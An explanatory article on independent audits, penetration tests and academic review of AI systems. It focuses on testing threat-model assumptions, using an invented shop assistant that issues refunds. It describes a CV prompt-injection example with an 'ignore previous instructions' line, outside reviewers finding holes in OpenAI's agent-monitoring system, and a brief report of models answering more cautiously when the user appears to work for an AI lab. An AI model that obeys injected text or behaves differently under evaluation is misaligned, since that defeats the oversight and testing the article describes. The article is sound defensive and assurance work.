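# Independent security audits, penetration tests and academic review of AI systems: how outsiders test the assumptions in a threat model

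## Threat models, their assumptions and the three kinds of outside check

In an independent security assessment, people who neither built nor run a system examine its defences. Software companies have paid for these assessments for decades, and academic researchers also do them without being asked. AI systems now get both kinds. Some assessors read the design and the code, some try to break in, and some publish research on the weaknesses they find. All of them test a threat model, which is the owner's account of what could go wrong and why it will not, and much of the value of their work comes from finding mistakes in that account.

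### What a threat model contains

A threat model sets out the assets worth protecting, the attackers the owner expects, the access and means those attackers have, and the defences that should stop them. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) write in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that it can take the form of a long design document, an operations guide or even the rules of a bug bounty (a standing offer of money for reported flaws). They regard it as the main engineering record of a design's security analysis. Shostack's method for producing one is to ask what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well.

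*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a system that reads job applicants' CVs and scores them for a recruiter. For this system, the assets might be the applicants' personal data and the integrity of the scores. The attackers might be an applicant who wants an interview and a thief who wants the data. The applicant can only upload a file, while the thief can reach the login page. The defences are passwords, a filter on uploads and a recruiter who reads the shortlist.

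A useful threat model also states what the system does not protect against. Designers often exclude attackers with physical access to the hardware, for instance, or administrators who turn against their employer. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, would like threat models to be so complete that anyone who thinks of a new threat can tell at once whether the system claims to withstand it, though they concede that this is a distant goal.

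### Why the assumptions matter more than the list of attacks

An assumption is a claim the threat model depends on, such as "The applicant can upload a file and do nothing else." If it is false, the security argument fails. Leaving an attack off the list exposes a team to that attack, but a false assumption may defeat every defence built on it.

In the nineteenth century the Belgian designer Henri Brialmont fortified his country with a string of underground fortresses. The lecture slides *Some Thoughts on Threat Modelling* say he assumed that nobody could move guns of more than 210 mm calibre over land, because no road or bridge built for horse-drawn traffic could take the weight. A list of every known way to shell a fort would have helped him only while that assumption about roads and bridges held.

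Cash machines are a better-documented case. The makers of bank encryption equipment worried most about technically skilled attacks. In 1993 Anderson described in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* how thieves took the money, drawing on interviews with former bank employees and criminals and on victims' statements. He concluded that the designers' threat model was wrong, because most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures. Only two of the technical cases that most worried the equipment industry had led to losses, and both could as easily count as blunders. At one bank, senior managers and auditors created a secret key to share with VISA and typed it in through a laptop lent by a contractor, who had set the laptop to log everything. He later used the captured key to decrypt the one from which the bank derived its customers' PINs, which he said he did for fun. He did not need to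 break the encryption, because the bank had wrongly trusted the laptop.

Anderson was advising customers who were suing the banks, and he gathered cases where he could find them, so his paper is weak evidence for exact proportions. It still strongly supports the claim that a whole industry can put its defenses in the wrong place.

Writing an assumption down lets other people act when it fails. Hall and colleagues give the example of SIDH, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The researchers who broke it could state in the same paper that their attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that would resist attacks by quantum computers. But a written assumption may still be hard to check against the deployed system. Even formal security proofs start from axioms, and *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) reports one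 that researchers found false in practice. An attacker could exploit the false axiom to make the compiled program compute an unexpected result.

### What is particular to AI systems

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, with the usual assumptions about passwords, servers and staff, but some assumptions are specific to the AI model inside it.

One assumption concerns the asset to be protected, such as a model's weights. These are the numerical parameters set during training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards. In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include theft of weights and sabotage of models among the risks that auditors should cover. They find that conventional security auditing is mature and widely used, but that outside checks on the protection of weights are far less developed.

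An applicant might also hide a line in a CV that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the system treats text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which programmers fixed with queries that keep commands and data strictly apart. David C argues that there may be no such fix for a language model, because the model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between an instruction and a document. This argument is based on how the models work and does not measure how often attacks succeed, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that the system will treat a CV only as something to score.

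The harm grows when the model's output triggers tools, such as a program that sends email or changes a record. An attacker who controls the text may then control the tool, so David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tool.

Behaviour also varies from run to run. Products commonly choose each token partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and work a minute later. If an attack succeeds once in a hundred independent tries, a tester who makes twenty tries has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker with a script can keep trying. The user's identity may matter too. In September 2026 Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported on an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. The effects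 were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same under test as it does in use.

Finally, the system may change during the assessment, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues describe mid-evaluation updates that invalidated earlier results, and providers that switched to weaker versions of a model when load was heavy without telling anyone.

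### Why insiders miss their own assumptions

In Anderson's study, English banks believed that a security fault would scatter false withdrawals at random across the country. Most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks blamed careless customers and became more confident in their system. But bank employees who stole cards and PINs also used machines near the victim, so the pattern should have made the banks suspect their staff.

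Anderson blamed much of the trouble on missing feedback. After an air crash, investigators from several organisations publish what went wrong and pilots learn from it, whereas banks and governments kept their failures quiet. Brundage and colleagues add two causes from inside the organisation. Members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves, and a company that wants to ship a product has a reason to press its safety staff for a narrow review or an early sign-off.

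Honest experts with no commercial stake also miss things. The Needham–Schroeder protocol, a set of messages for secure communication, contained a flaw that Gavin Lowe later corrected. *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) re-examines the protocol to find which assumptions might have allowed the flaw, and identifies further assumptions in Lowe's correction.

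### The three kinds of check

A security audit is a commissioned review of design, code, configuration or practice against stated claims or a standard. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in, within an agreed scope and time, to show what an attacker could do. Academic review is examination by researchers who publish their methods and results and usually have no contract with the developer.

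| | Security audit | Penetration test | Academic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the owner | Usually the owner | Universities, grant-makers or the researchers themselves |
| What access | Documents, code, settings, staff | Whatever the agreed scope allows, from a public account to inside knowledge | Usually no more than any user has |
| What question | Do the design and practice match the claims? | How far could an attacker get? | Is the assumption true, here and in similar systems? |
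| When it stops | When the auditor has covered the agreed items | When the agreed time runs out | When the researchers have a result to publish |
| Who sees the result | The owner, and the public if the owner agrees | The owner, and others if the owner agrees | Everyone, often after the owner has had time for a fix |

Real engagements mix these kinds of check. One firm may review the code and then attack the running product, and some owners promise before an audit starts that they will publish the report. Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" more broadly, for a review of a company's whole conduct on safety and security, with graded levels of assurance.

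The row on stopping matters most to anyone who relies on a report. A tester who gets in has shown that the defences fail against an attacker of similar skill and effort, but one who runs out of time without getting in has shown much less, because a government's hackers may have more skill and no deadline. If there is no academic paper on a product, that may just mean nobody has examined it.

A developer's own testing is not an outside check, even when it uses the same techniques. The developer's red team (staff who attack the product on purpose) may know the system better than any outsider and find more faults, but it works for the same employer as the designers and often shares their assumptions. Outside testing adds to internal testing but cannot replace it.

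Other tests measure what a model is able to do, such as plan a cyberattack or help a novice with dangerous chemistry. A low score does not show that the weights are safe from thieves, or that a hidden line in a CV will have no effect. This distinction is easy to miss because much outside work on AI is of this sort. Brundage and colleagues find that when developers give outsiders confidential information, the assessments generally concern a model's capabilities and, increasingly, its tendencies, such as deception. Few outsiders have examined whether the protections suffice against a clearly defined threat model.

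### From ciphers to AI

The case for outside scrutiny is older than computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows the system. Cryptographers apply the idea in competitions run by NIST, the US standards institute, where every candidate must have a fully public description and anyone may attack it.

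Computers shared by many people raised a broader problem. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) listed weaknesses in staff, hardware, software and, above all, communications. During the 1970s, government and industry sponsored "tiger teams" to break into systems and find security flaws (LIMSWiki, *Penetration test*). In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) called the techniques of the day "quite primitive". By penetration testing they meant searching system source materials for flaws by hand, which is closer to what an auditor does now.

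An assessment of Multics in the 1970s found significant weaknesses, even though the operating system was more secure than its contemporaries. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) thought the individual flaws mattered considerably less than the demonstration that malicious software, such as a hidden trap door, could subvert the protection mechanism.

Companies often responded to academic researchers' reports with legal threats and attacks on the researchers' reputations. The two sides took decades to settle on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw to the owner privately and publishes after a delay. Hall and colleagues think AI is at a similarly early stage, with terms of service that forbid or discourage the necessary research. Commissioned testing of AI has moved faster. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before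 release, and on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies. Krywko points out that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

### The missing threat models

Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models. This is a judgement based on the literature and their own experience, and they give no count. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they know the practice first-hand, and some stand to gain if auditing grows.

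One exception is Meta's published threat model for Private Processing, a service intended to keep data confidential while an AI system works on it. Kohnfelder and Shostack list it among more than a dozen examples, most from other kinds of software, and say they made no formal survey. This one document does not contradict the claim about what companies typically do.

The usual objection to publishing a threat model is that it shows attackers where to strike, and the objection has some merit. AI developers withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and Kohnfelder and Shostack themselves expect owners to redact internal documents before release. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a design can slow an attacker down, but they argue that secrecy leaves the flaws in place and that owners who rely on it tend to feel safer than they are.

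Without the threat model, a customer who receives a clean report (one with no serious findings within its scope) cannot tell whether the assessor considered a dishonest employee, a hostile document, or only a stranger at the login page. The customer also cannot safely compare two reports because, according to Brundage and colleagues, assessors work from such different threat models that comparisons become difficult or meaningless. The customer can still ask to read the threat model under a confidentiality agreement. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this better than nothing, though it misses errors that more readers would have caught.

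## Writing the assumptions so that an outsider can test them

An assessor cannot test the statement "customer data is secure", because nobody has said what would prove it wrong. "The order search never returns another customer's record" is easier to test, since a single such record would disprove it. To write claims like this, a team diagrams the system, then records what must be true at each boundary and what observation would disprove it.

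In an invented example, an online shop has an assistant that reads customers' e-mail, searches an order database and issues refunds of up to £100. The shop runs the assistant's program on rented cloud servers, and the program sends its prompts to a language model that another company hosts.

### Drawing the system

A data-flow diagram shows the people, programs and data stores in a system, with arrows for the data that passes between them. A dashed line, called a trust boundary, marks each place where data or requests arrive from a party that the receiver has no good reason to trust.

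In the shop's diagram, a customer sends an e-mail. The program combines it with order records into a prompt and sends that to the model provider. The model's output comes back, perhaps with a request to search or to refund, which the program passes to the database or the payment service. Two more boundaries lie underneath the software, one between the program and the cloud company's administrators, and one between the machine and anybody who can touch it.

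A team can easily draw a data-flow diagram without showing which machine each program runs on or who administers it. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, found that people often use assumptions to record what such a diagram cannot express, such as which data stores have copies on several machines. A second sketch that shows the machines and administrators helps.

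### Turning an answer into a claim

The team asks at each boundary what must be true for the system to stay safe if the party on the other side is hostile. The first answers tend to be imprecise. Van Landuyt and Joosen collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of a single document-delivery service, 91 by master's students and five by experts. About 59 per cent of the assumptions excluded threats from further analysis. Only 30 per cent included their effect on the threat model, and about 9 per cent mentioned the attacker. One assumption, "Encryption keys are stored safely", excludes several threats without specifying where the keys are or who might reach them.

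Most of these people were students with two and a half hours to finish, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams. But the five experts used an even larger share of their assumptions (28 of 38) to exclude threats.

If an assumption that excludes threats turns out to be false, the team has to bring those threats back into the model. Each entry should therefore name the threats the assumption excludes and the observation that would refute it. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Shostack with fields for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to talk to, and who is following it up.

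"The limit is enforced outside the model" is still ambiguous, because the limit could apply to each refund, each order or each customer. If the program only compares each request with £100, ten requests for £90 on the same order will all pass. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a guard of this kind as a monitor with a state, a decision function and an update function. For the shop, the state is the amount already refunded on an order. The decision function adds the new request to that amount and compares the sum with £100, and the update function records each refund that goes through. Writing the claim this way also helps a tester find a possible attack. If two requests arrive together and the program decides on both before it updates the total, both may pass.

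### Six assumptions and the checks that suit them

| Assumption | Claim an outsider can test | Observation that refutes it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is enforced outside the model | The payment program rejects any refund that would take an order's total above £100, whatever the model requests | Payment records show more than £100 refunded on one order | Code audit, then one live attempt |
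| Retrieval returns only that customer's records | While serving one customer, the database sends the program no other customer's record | The database log shows customer B's order returned during customer A's request | Penetration test with two test accounts |
| The model provider keeps no prompts | No part of a prompt remains with the provider after the reply | An invented detail from a prompt turns up later | Planted marker data |
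| A filter stops injected instructions | No text in an e-mail produces a refund that the shop's rules forbid | One such refund | Adaptive attack by researchers |
| Cloud administrators cannot read prompts | No administrator account can obtain a readable prompt from memory, logs, backups or keys | A test administrator recovers a planted sentence | Audit of code and configuration |
| Attackers have no physical access | Only named staff can reach the servers, and the owner trusts all of them | An unlisted person reaches a server | Site inspection, with hardware research on what that person could extract |

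A code audit suits the refund limit because the auditor can trace every route to the payment service, including one that only the night support team uses. A penetration tester sees only the routes she happens to trigger, and researchers attacking the filter learn how often they can fool the model but not whether the refund is paid. The test also includes a live attempt because the running software may differ from the code the auditor read.

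Reading the retrieval code may be misleading. The query may correctly request only one customer's orders while the live database account has permission to read everyone's, so a small change to the request exposes all of them. A tester with accounts for customers A and B can try such a change. She needs the database log as well as the assistant's replies, because the model may receive customer B's order while answering customer A and leave it out of the reply.

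An audit of the shop's code shows what the shop sends to the model provider, but not what the provider does with it. A penetration test normally stops at the same point, because the shop can't authorise an attack on another company. One easy test of a promise of "zero data retention" is to plant in a prompt an e-mail address that exists nowhere else. If a message ever arrives at that address, someone kept the prompt, which refutes the promise. If nothing arrives, the shop has learned little, because a provider could store prompts for years without using them.

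Testers who know how the filter works should attack it, because a developer can tune a filter to any fixed set of test cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which about a quarter of the attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. That model dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The review also finds that existing defences only partly reduce the risk. A code auditor can confirm that every e-mail passes through the filter, but if the filter is itself a trained model, reading the code won't show what it lets through. The shop should expect this assumption to fail and make sure that the refund limit and the retrieval rule still hold when it does.

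To keep cloud administrators from reading prompts, the shop might rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that administrators usually also have a control plane, a set of interfaces through which they can copy or reconfigure services and change security policies. An auditor would read the policy that releases the decryption keys and check that it requires attestation, the hardware's signed report of which software is running. A penetration tester with a customer's login cannot reach the control plane, and planted data would not reveal an administrator who reads a prompt and does nothing with it. The claim also has to cover the model provider's cloud, since the prompts go there too.

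Testers who work only over a network can't test assumptions about physical access. Hardware researchers can show what someone holding the machine could extract from that type of processor, and a site inspection tests who could get hold of the machine. The last two rows of the table also conflict. Some of the cloud company's staff have both administrator access and physical access, so an owner who distrusts them as administrators can't tacitly trust them with the hardware.

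### When the model refuses and when the system blocks

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 200 e-mails demanding £500, and the model declines every one. The payment program never received a request above £100, so the test doesn't show whether the program enforces its £100 limit. According to an advisory published by SC Media, the central gap in AI security testing is that a team can show that a model behaves safely without showing that the system is secure.

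It proposes testing as if the model had cooperated with an attacker. The tester replaces the model with a short script that requests a £500 refund and watches what the payment program does. If the program rejects the request, the limit will stop that request even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. If the program pays, the model's good behaviour was the shop's only protection. Retrieval can be tested the same way, with a script that requests customer B's order while the program is serving customer A.

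The 200 refusals are still evidence about the model. If the test e-mails were a fair sample of what attackers send, the refusals would make a success rate above about 1.5 per cent unlikely. But they are not a fair sample, because attackers look for the unusual e-mail that works.

The model's behaviour still matters when the limit works. A fooled assistant can refund £100 on each of a thousand orders, or tell a customer in writing that £500 is on its way, and the payment check won't stop either. The shop needs evidence about both the limit and the model's behaviour, filed under different claims.

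A later change to the system can invalidate a good test result. If the shop starts issuing vouchers, for example, it will have a second way to pay customers, which the £100 check may not cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The shop can list beside each claim the changes that would require a new test.

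### Defeaters: writing down the reasons for doubt

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim in an assurance case a defeater. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as being safe to use. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters into three types, using the keypad of a medical device as an example. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as users who read the same key marking differently. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, experts reviewed the keypad, but its design has since changed. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the conclusion, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the logs may show no user errors only because there were too few trials to reveal the ambiguity.

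Suppose the shop's evidence for its refund limit is a report of 50 blocked requests. Following the authors' wording, an assessor might write:

- Unless two simultaneous refunds both pass (rebutting).
- But the tester used last month's version (undermining).
- Unless the tester tried only card refunds (undercutting).

An outsider can see from each line what to try next. Goodenough and colleagues call a successful test result meaningless unless we know which doubt it removes. They express confidence as a count, such as four doubts eliminated out of six. This count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, and they care more about the doubts that remain.

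*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains what to do with a doubt after investigating it. If the doubt is correct, the owner changes the argument, and possibly the system, or accepts the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the doubt is wrong, the owner keeps it on file with the answer, for the next assessor who raises it.

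In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard card for each doubt, with fields for its source, scope, rationale and underlying assumptions, the risk left after any fix, and the events that should reopen it. They drew the fields from 46 papers and tried the card on two case studies. They leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards help assessors find more flaws. They also repeat Rushby's warning that a challenge without a defined scope is not falsifiable. For example, the doubt "the filter might fail somehow" is too vague to test, and so is the claim "the filter works".

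An argument that needs many claims to be true at once is less likely to hold than any one of them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system could not give meaningful help to cyberattackers. Treating the fragment's seven components as independent, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each to be 95 per cent confident in the whole. By the same arithmetic, if the shop's security needs all six assumptions and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is about 74 per cent, which is a good reason to design the system to depend on fewer assumptions.

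### What checklists add and what they leave out

A team that asks "what must be true?" at a boundary may run out of ideas, and checklists can help. STRIDE, which began at Microsoft, lists six types of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts can go through the diagram one element at a time or, as *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes, one interaction at a time, which fits the boundary question better. When the shop's team checks the arrow for incoming e-mail against "spoofing", they should ask how the assistant knows who sent a message.

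*TRACE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, lists STRIDE's known weaknesses. STRIDE produces too many threats to handle on a large diagram, depends on the quality of the drawing, and has categories that do not cover who the actor is or whether the action was authorised. The last gap matters for AI agents because, when a hidden instruction triggers a refund that nobody at the shop wanted, the payment service still receives a genuine request from the genuine program.

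MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI more directly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, with mitigations, and say MITRE created it because traditional models miss some of the attack routes that AI opens. Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), values it as a shared vocabulary and says that teams without one often overlook risks or just fill in checklists. An owner and an assessor who both use its terms are less likely to mean different attacks by the same word.

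The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open-source community, publishes a shorter list of ten risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. These correspond to the shop's filter, retrieval rule and refund limit. Excessive agency rose to third place as developers gave models more tools, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. A separate list covers autonomous agents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the ranking rests mainly on a community vote, which did not always match the incident data that OWASP analysed for the first time this year. A shop should not treat the list as a ranking of its own risks.

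None of the ten headings mentions a cloud administrator or someone who can physically open the machine. A general list also can't include the details that matter in the shop's case, such as whether the £100 applies to a refund or an order, so someone who knows the system has to turn "excessive agency" into a claim about the payment program.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The shop's six assumptions have at least two gaps. The retrieval rule refers to "that customer", which assumes that an e-mail comes from the person whose address it bears, but senders can forge addresses. The filter checks only e-mail, but hostile text can also arrive in the gift message a customer types when placing an order. The database stores that message, and the assistant later reads it unfiltered. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* includes database records among the sources that can carry injected instructions.

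An assessor can find unstated assumptions by asking basic questions about the nouns in the threat model, such as who counts as a customer and who can write to an order record. She can also compare the diagram with the live network, and may find an error-monitoring service that receives a copy of every prompt. She can ask support staff what happens when a refund gets stuck. If they raise the limit by hand, the payment program has a route that is missing from the diagram. Finally, she can ask several employees separately to suppose that a thief has taken £50,000 through the assistant and explain how he did it.

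Outsiders don't share the owner's blind spots, and Barrett and colleagues recommend giving some of them the explicit goal of finding flaws in the reasoning. But an outsider who takes her scope from the owner's threat model loses much of this advantage. The shop assumes that an e-mail address identifies a customer, so its threat model has no entry for forged e-mail. The scope copied from that model leaves out the mail server, so the tester sends no forged e-mail and the shop receives a clean report.

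*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compares STRIDE with a variant in which analysts skip threats to any element they assume existing security protects. This saves time, but if the assumption is wrong, nobody will look at that element again.

An exclusion does less harm when it is written down, because readers can see it. *AgentArmor* (2025), which presents a defence against prompt injection, states that it does not protect against a tool that misreports its output. An organisation that wants to use the defence then knows to ask who can alter its tools.

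The assessor can sketch the system and list her own assumptions before reading the owner's threat model. Anything that appears only on her list is a candidate for the scope. She still reads the owner's model, because ignoring it would waste paid days on rediscovering what the staff already know. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria and to adjust the scope as issues emerge. An assessor who notices the gift message halfway through could then still test it.

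## Choosing the assessor and agreeing access, pay and publication

The assessor's contract with the shop determines whether she may test the gift message. It also determines much of what a reader of her report would want to know, such as whether she saw the code and whether the shop could remove a paragraph. The two sides can settle these terms most easily before the work starts, when neither knows what she will find.

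Such contracts usually stay private, but several organisations that assess AI developers published the main terms of theirs in 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced agreements with four outside bodies: METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model; and Transluce. These assessors mainly examine whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether the company would notice, but they had to negotiate the same terms as a security assessor.

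### Competence

Testing the six assumptions about the shop requires someone who can trace payment code, someone who can fool a language model and someone who knows how cloud administrators reach data. One person rarely has all these skills. Miles Brundage, lead author on the frontier auditing proposal, suggests teams that combine people from an audit firm, a penetration-testing firm and a safety non-profit, and perhaps an academic. Kahn (2026) reports this suggestion in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* and adds that AI companies often lure away the few people who understand both the technology and its governance.

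A firm's reputation is weak evidence of how good the person it sends will be. The shop can ask who will do the work, and for an old report with the client's details removed. A good report lists what the testers tried without success, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the defences were strong or the test was short. The shop can also show each candidate one of its claims, such as the rule that the database never returns another customer's record, and ask how she would try to refute it. A candidate who only names a scanning tool has probably not understood the claim.

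### Independence and pay

The owner of a system usually chooses the assessor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again. An assessor who wants more work therefore has a reason to be gentle. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit from a private firm, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test another arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half the plants and assigned each an auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then remeasured the same pollutants at some plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also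 depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference did not come only from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

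The conflict of interest is the same in AI security, and a buyer should expect it to have some effect there too. The remedy is harder to copy. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare readings, but if a second penetration tester finds a flaw that the first did not report, the first may have been unlucky or less skilled rather than dishonest. Random assignment also needs many auditors who can do the same job, and few people can assess a trusted execution environment. In Gujarat, a regulator with the power to punish the plants read the reports, which gave the plants a reason to clean up, but no such regulator reads most AI assessments.

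The Gujarat auditors had to write down false numbers to please their clients, but a security assessor can do so by accepting a narrow scope and a short deadline, finding nothing, and reporting that truthfully. Central payment would not prevent this if the owner still wrote the scope. The experiment also introduced its changes together, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without the re-checks.

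The closest proposal for AI, made in a Tech Policy Press article, is for the leading companies to pool money for assessments. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would convene the founding members and supply the first capital. Assessors would then depend less on any single client. But the assessed companies' own association would have helped to set up the fund, whereas the Gujarat plants had no say in who audited them.

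Some assessors avoid the problem by refusing payment. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms, under which Transluce takes no fee but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious pressure, but both organisations still need OpenAI to give them access for future assessments, and a harsh report could make that less likely.

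By contrast, the primary audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent check.

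Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait out a cooling-off period before moving between an AI company and an audit role. They also want standard terms of engagement, so a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols for the November assessments have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

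OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives such approval rights as one reason to doubt the whole programme. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. An owner has a fair reason to refuse someone who is about to join a competitor. A contract can protect both sides by limiting the grounds for refusal and letting the assessor publish how many people the owner refused.

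The shop can't set up a central fund, but it can copy parts of the Gujarat design. Somebody other than the head of the team that built the assistant should choose the assessor. The shop should fix the fee in advance and pay it whatever the assessor finds. It can also have a second firm retest two of the six claims, and tell the first firm beforehand that it will do so.

### How much the assessor may see

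With outside-only access, an assessor sends inputs to a system and reads the outputs, as any customer could. Most outside work on AI models has taken this form. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that such access can't support a rigorous audit, and describes two further kinds.

The first kind of access is to the model's internals. A tester who has the weights can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the output, and use this to search for a successful attack methodically instead of guessing. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it is still capable of behaviour it normally refuses. The second kind of access is to the material around the model, including code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests, which helps an assessor decide where to look. The paper is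 a reasoned review of methods and does not compare the same audit run with and without access, so it gives no count of what outsiders miss. The argument for more access is still convincing, because an assessor who has it can always run the outsider's tests as well.

The second kind matters more for the shop. The shop does not have the model's weights, which belong to the provider, but it can hand over its own code, database logs and cloud settings. Without these, an assessor would probably never learn about the payment route that only the night support team uses.

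Many arrangements fall between outside-only access and full access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked through a remote connection, but OpenAI also gave it a "railfree" version of the model and the raw chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers). METR also received written answers to questions about key claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought.

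An assessor can also work inside the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says the two could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system and related safeguards. OpenAI says it has since patched them, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. The pilot shows that a developer can open its code to outsiders for three weeks under strict security. Nobody ran a parallel test from outside, so it does not show how many of the vulnerabilities an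 ordinary user might have found.

Owners have good reasons to limit access. Reuters found that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, which is plausible when the same few assessors work for several competitors. Keeping a copy of the weights or details of an unfixed flaw on an assessor's laptop also adds another place from which they could be stolen. In the July pilot, the material stayed in the building to reduce these risks. Casper and colleagues likewise recommend technical, physical and legal safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. These measures address much of the worry about leaks, but an owner may still refuse access simply because it does not want anyone to see the material, so a contract should require a stated reason for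 each refusal.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, supports draft EU rules that would settle part of the argument about access. Under the draft, the European Commission's access would include a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees.

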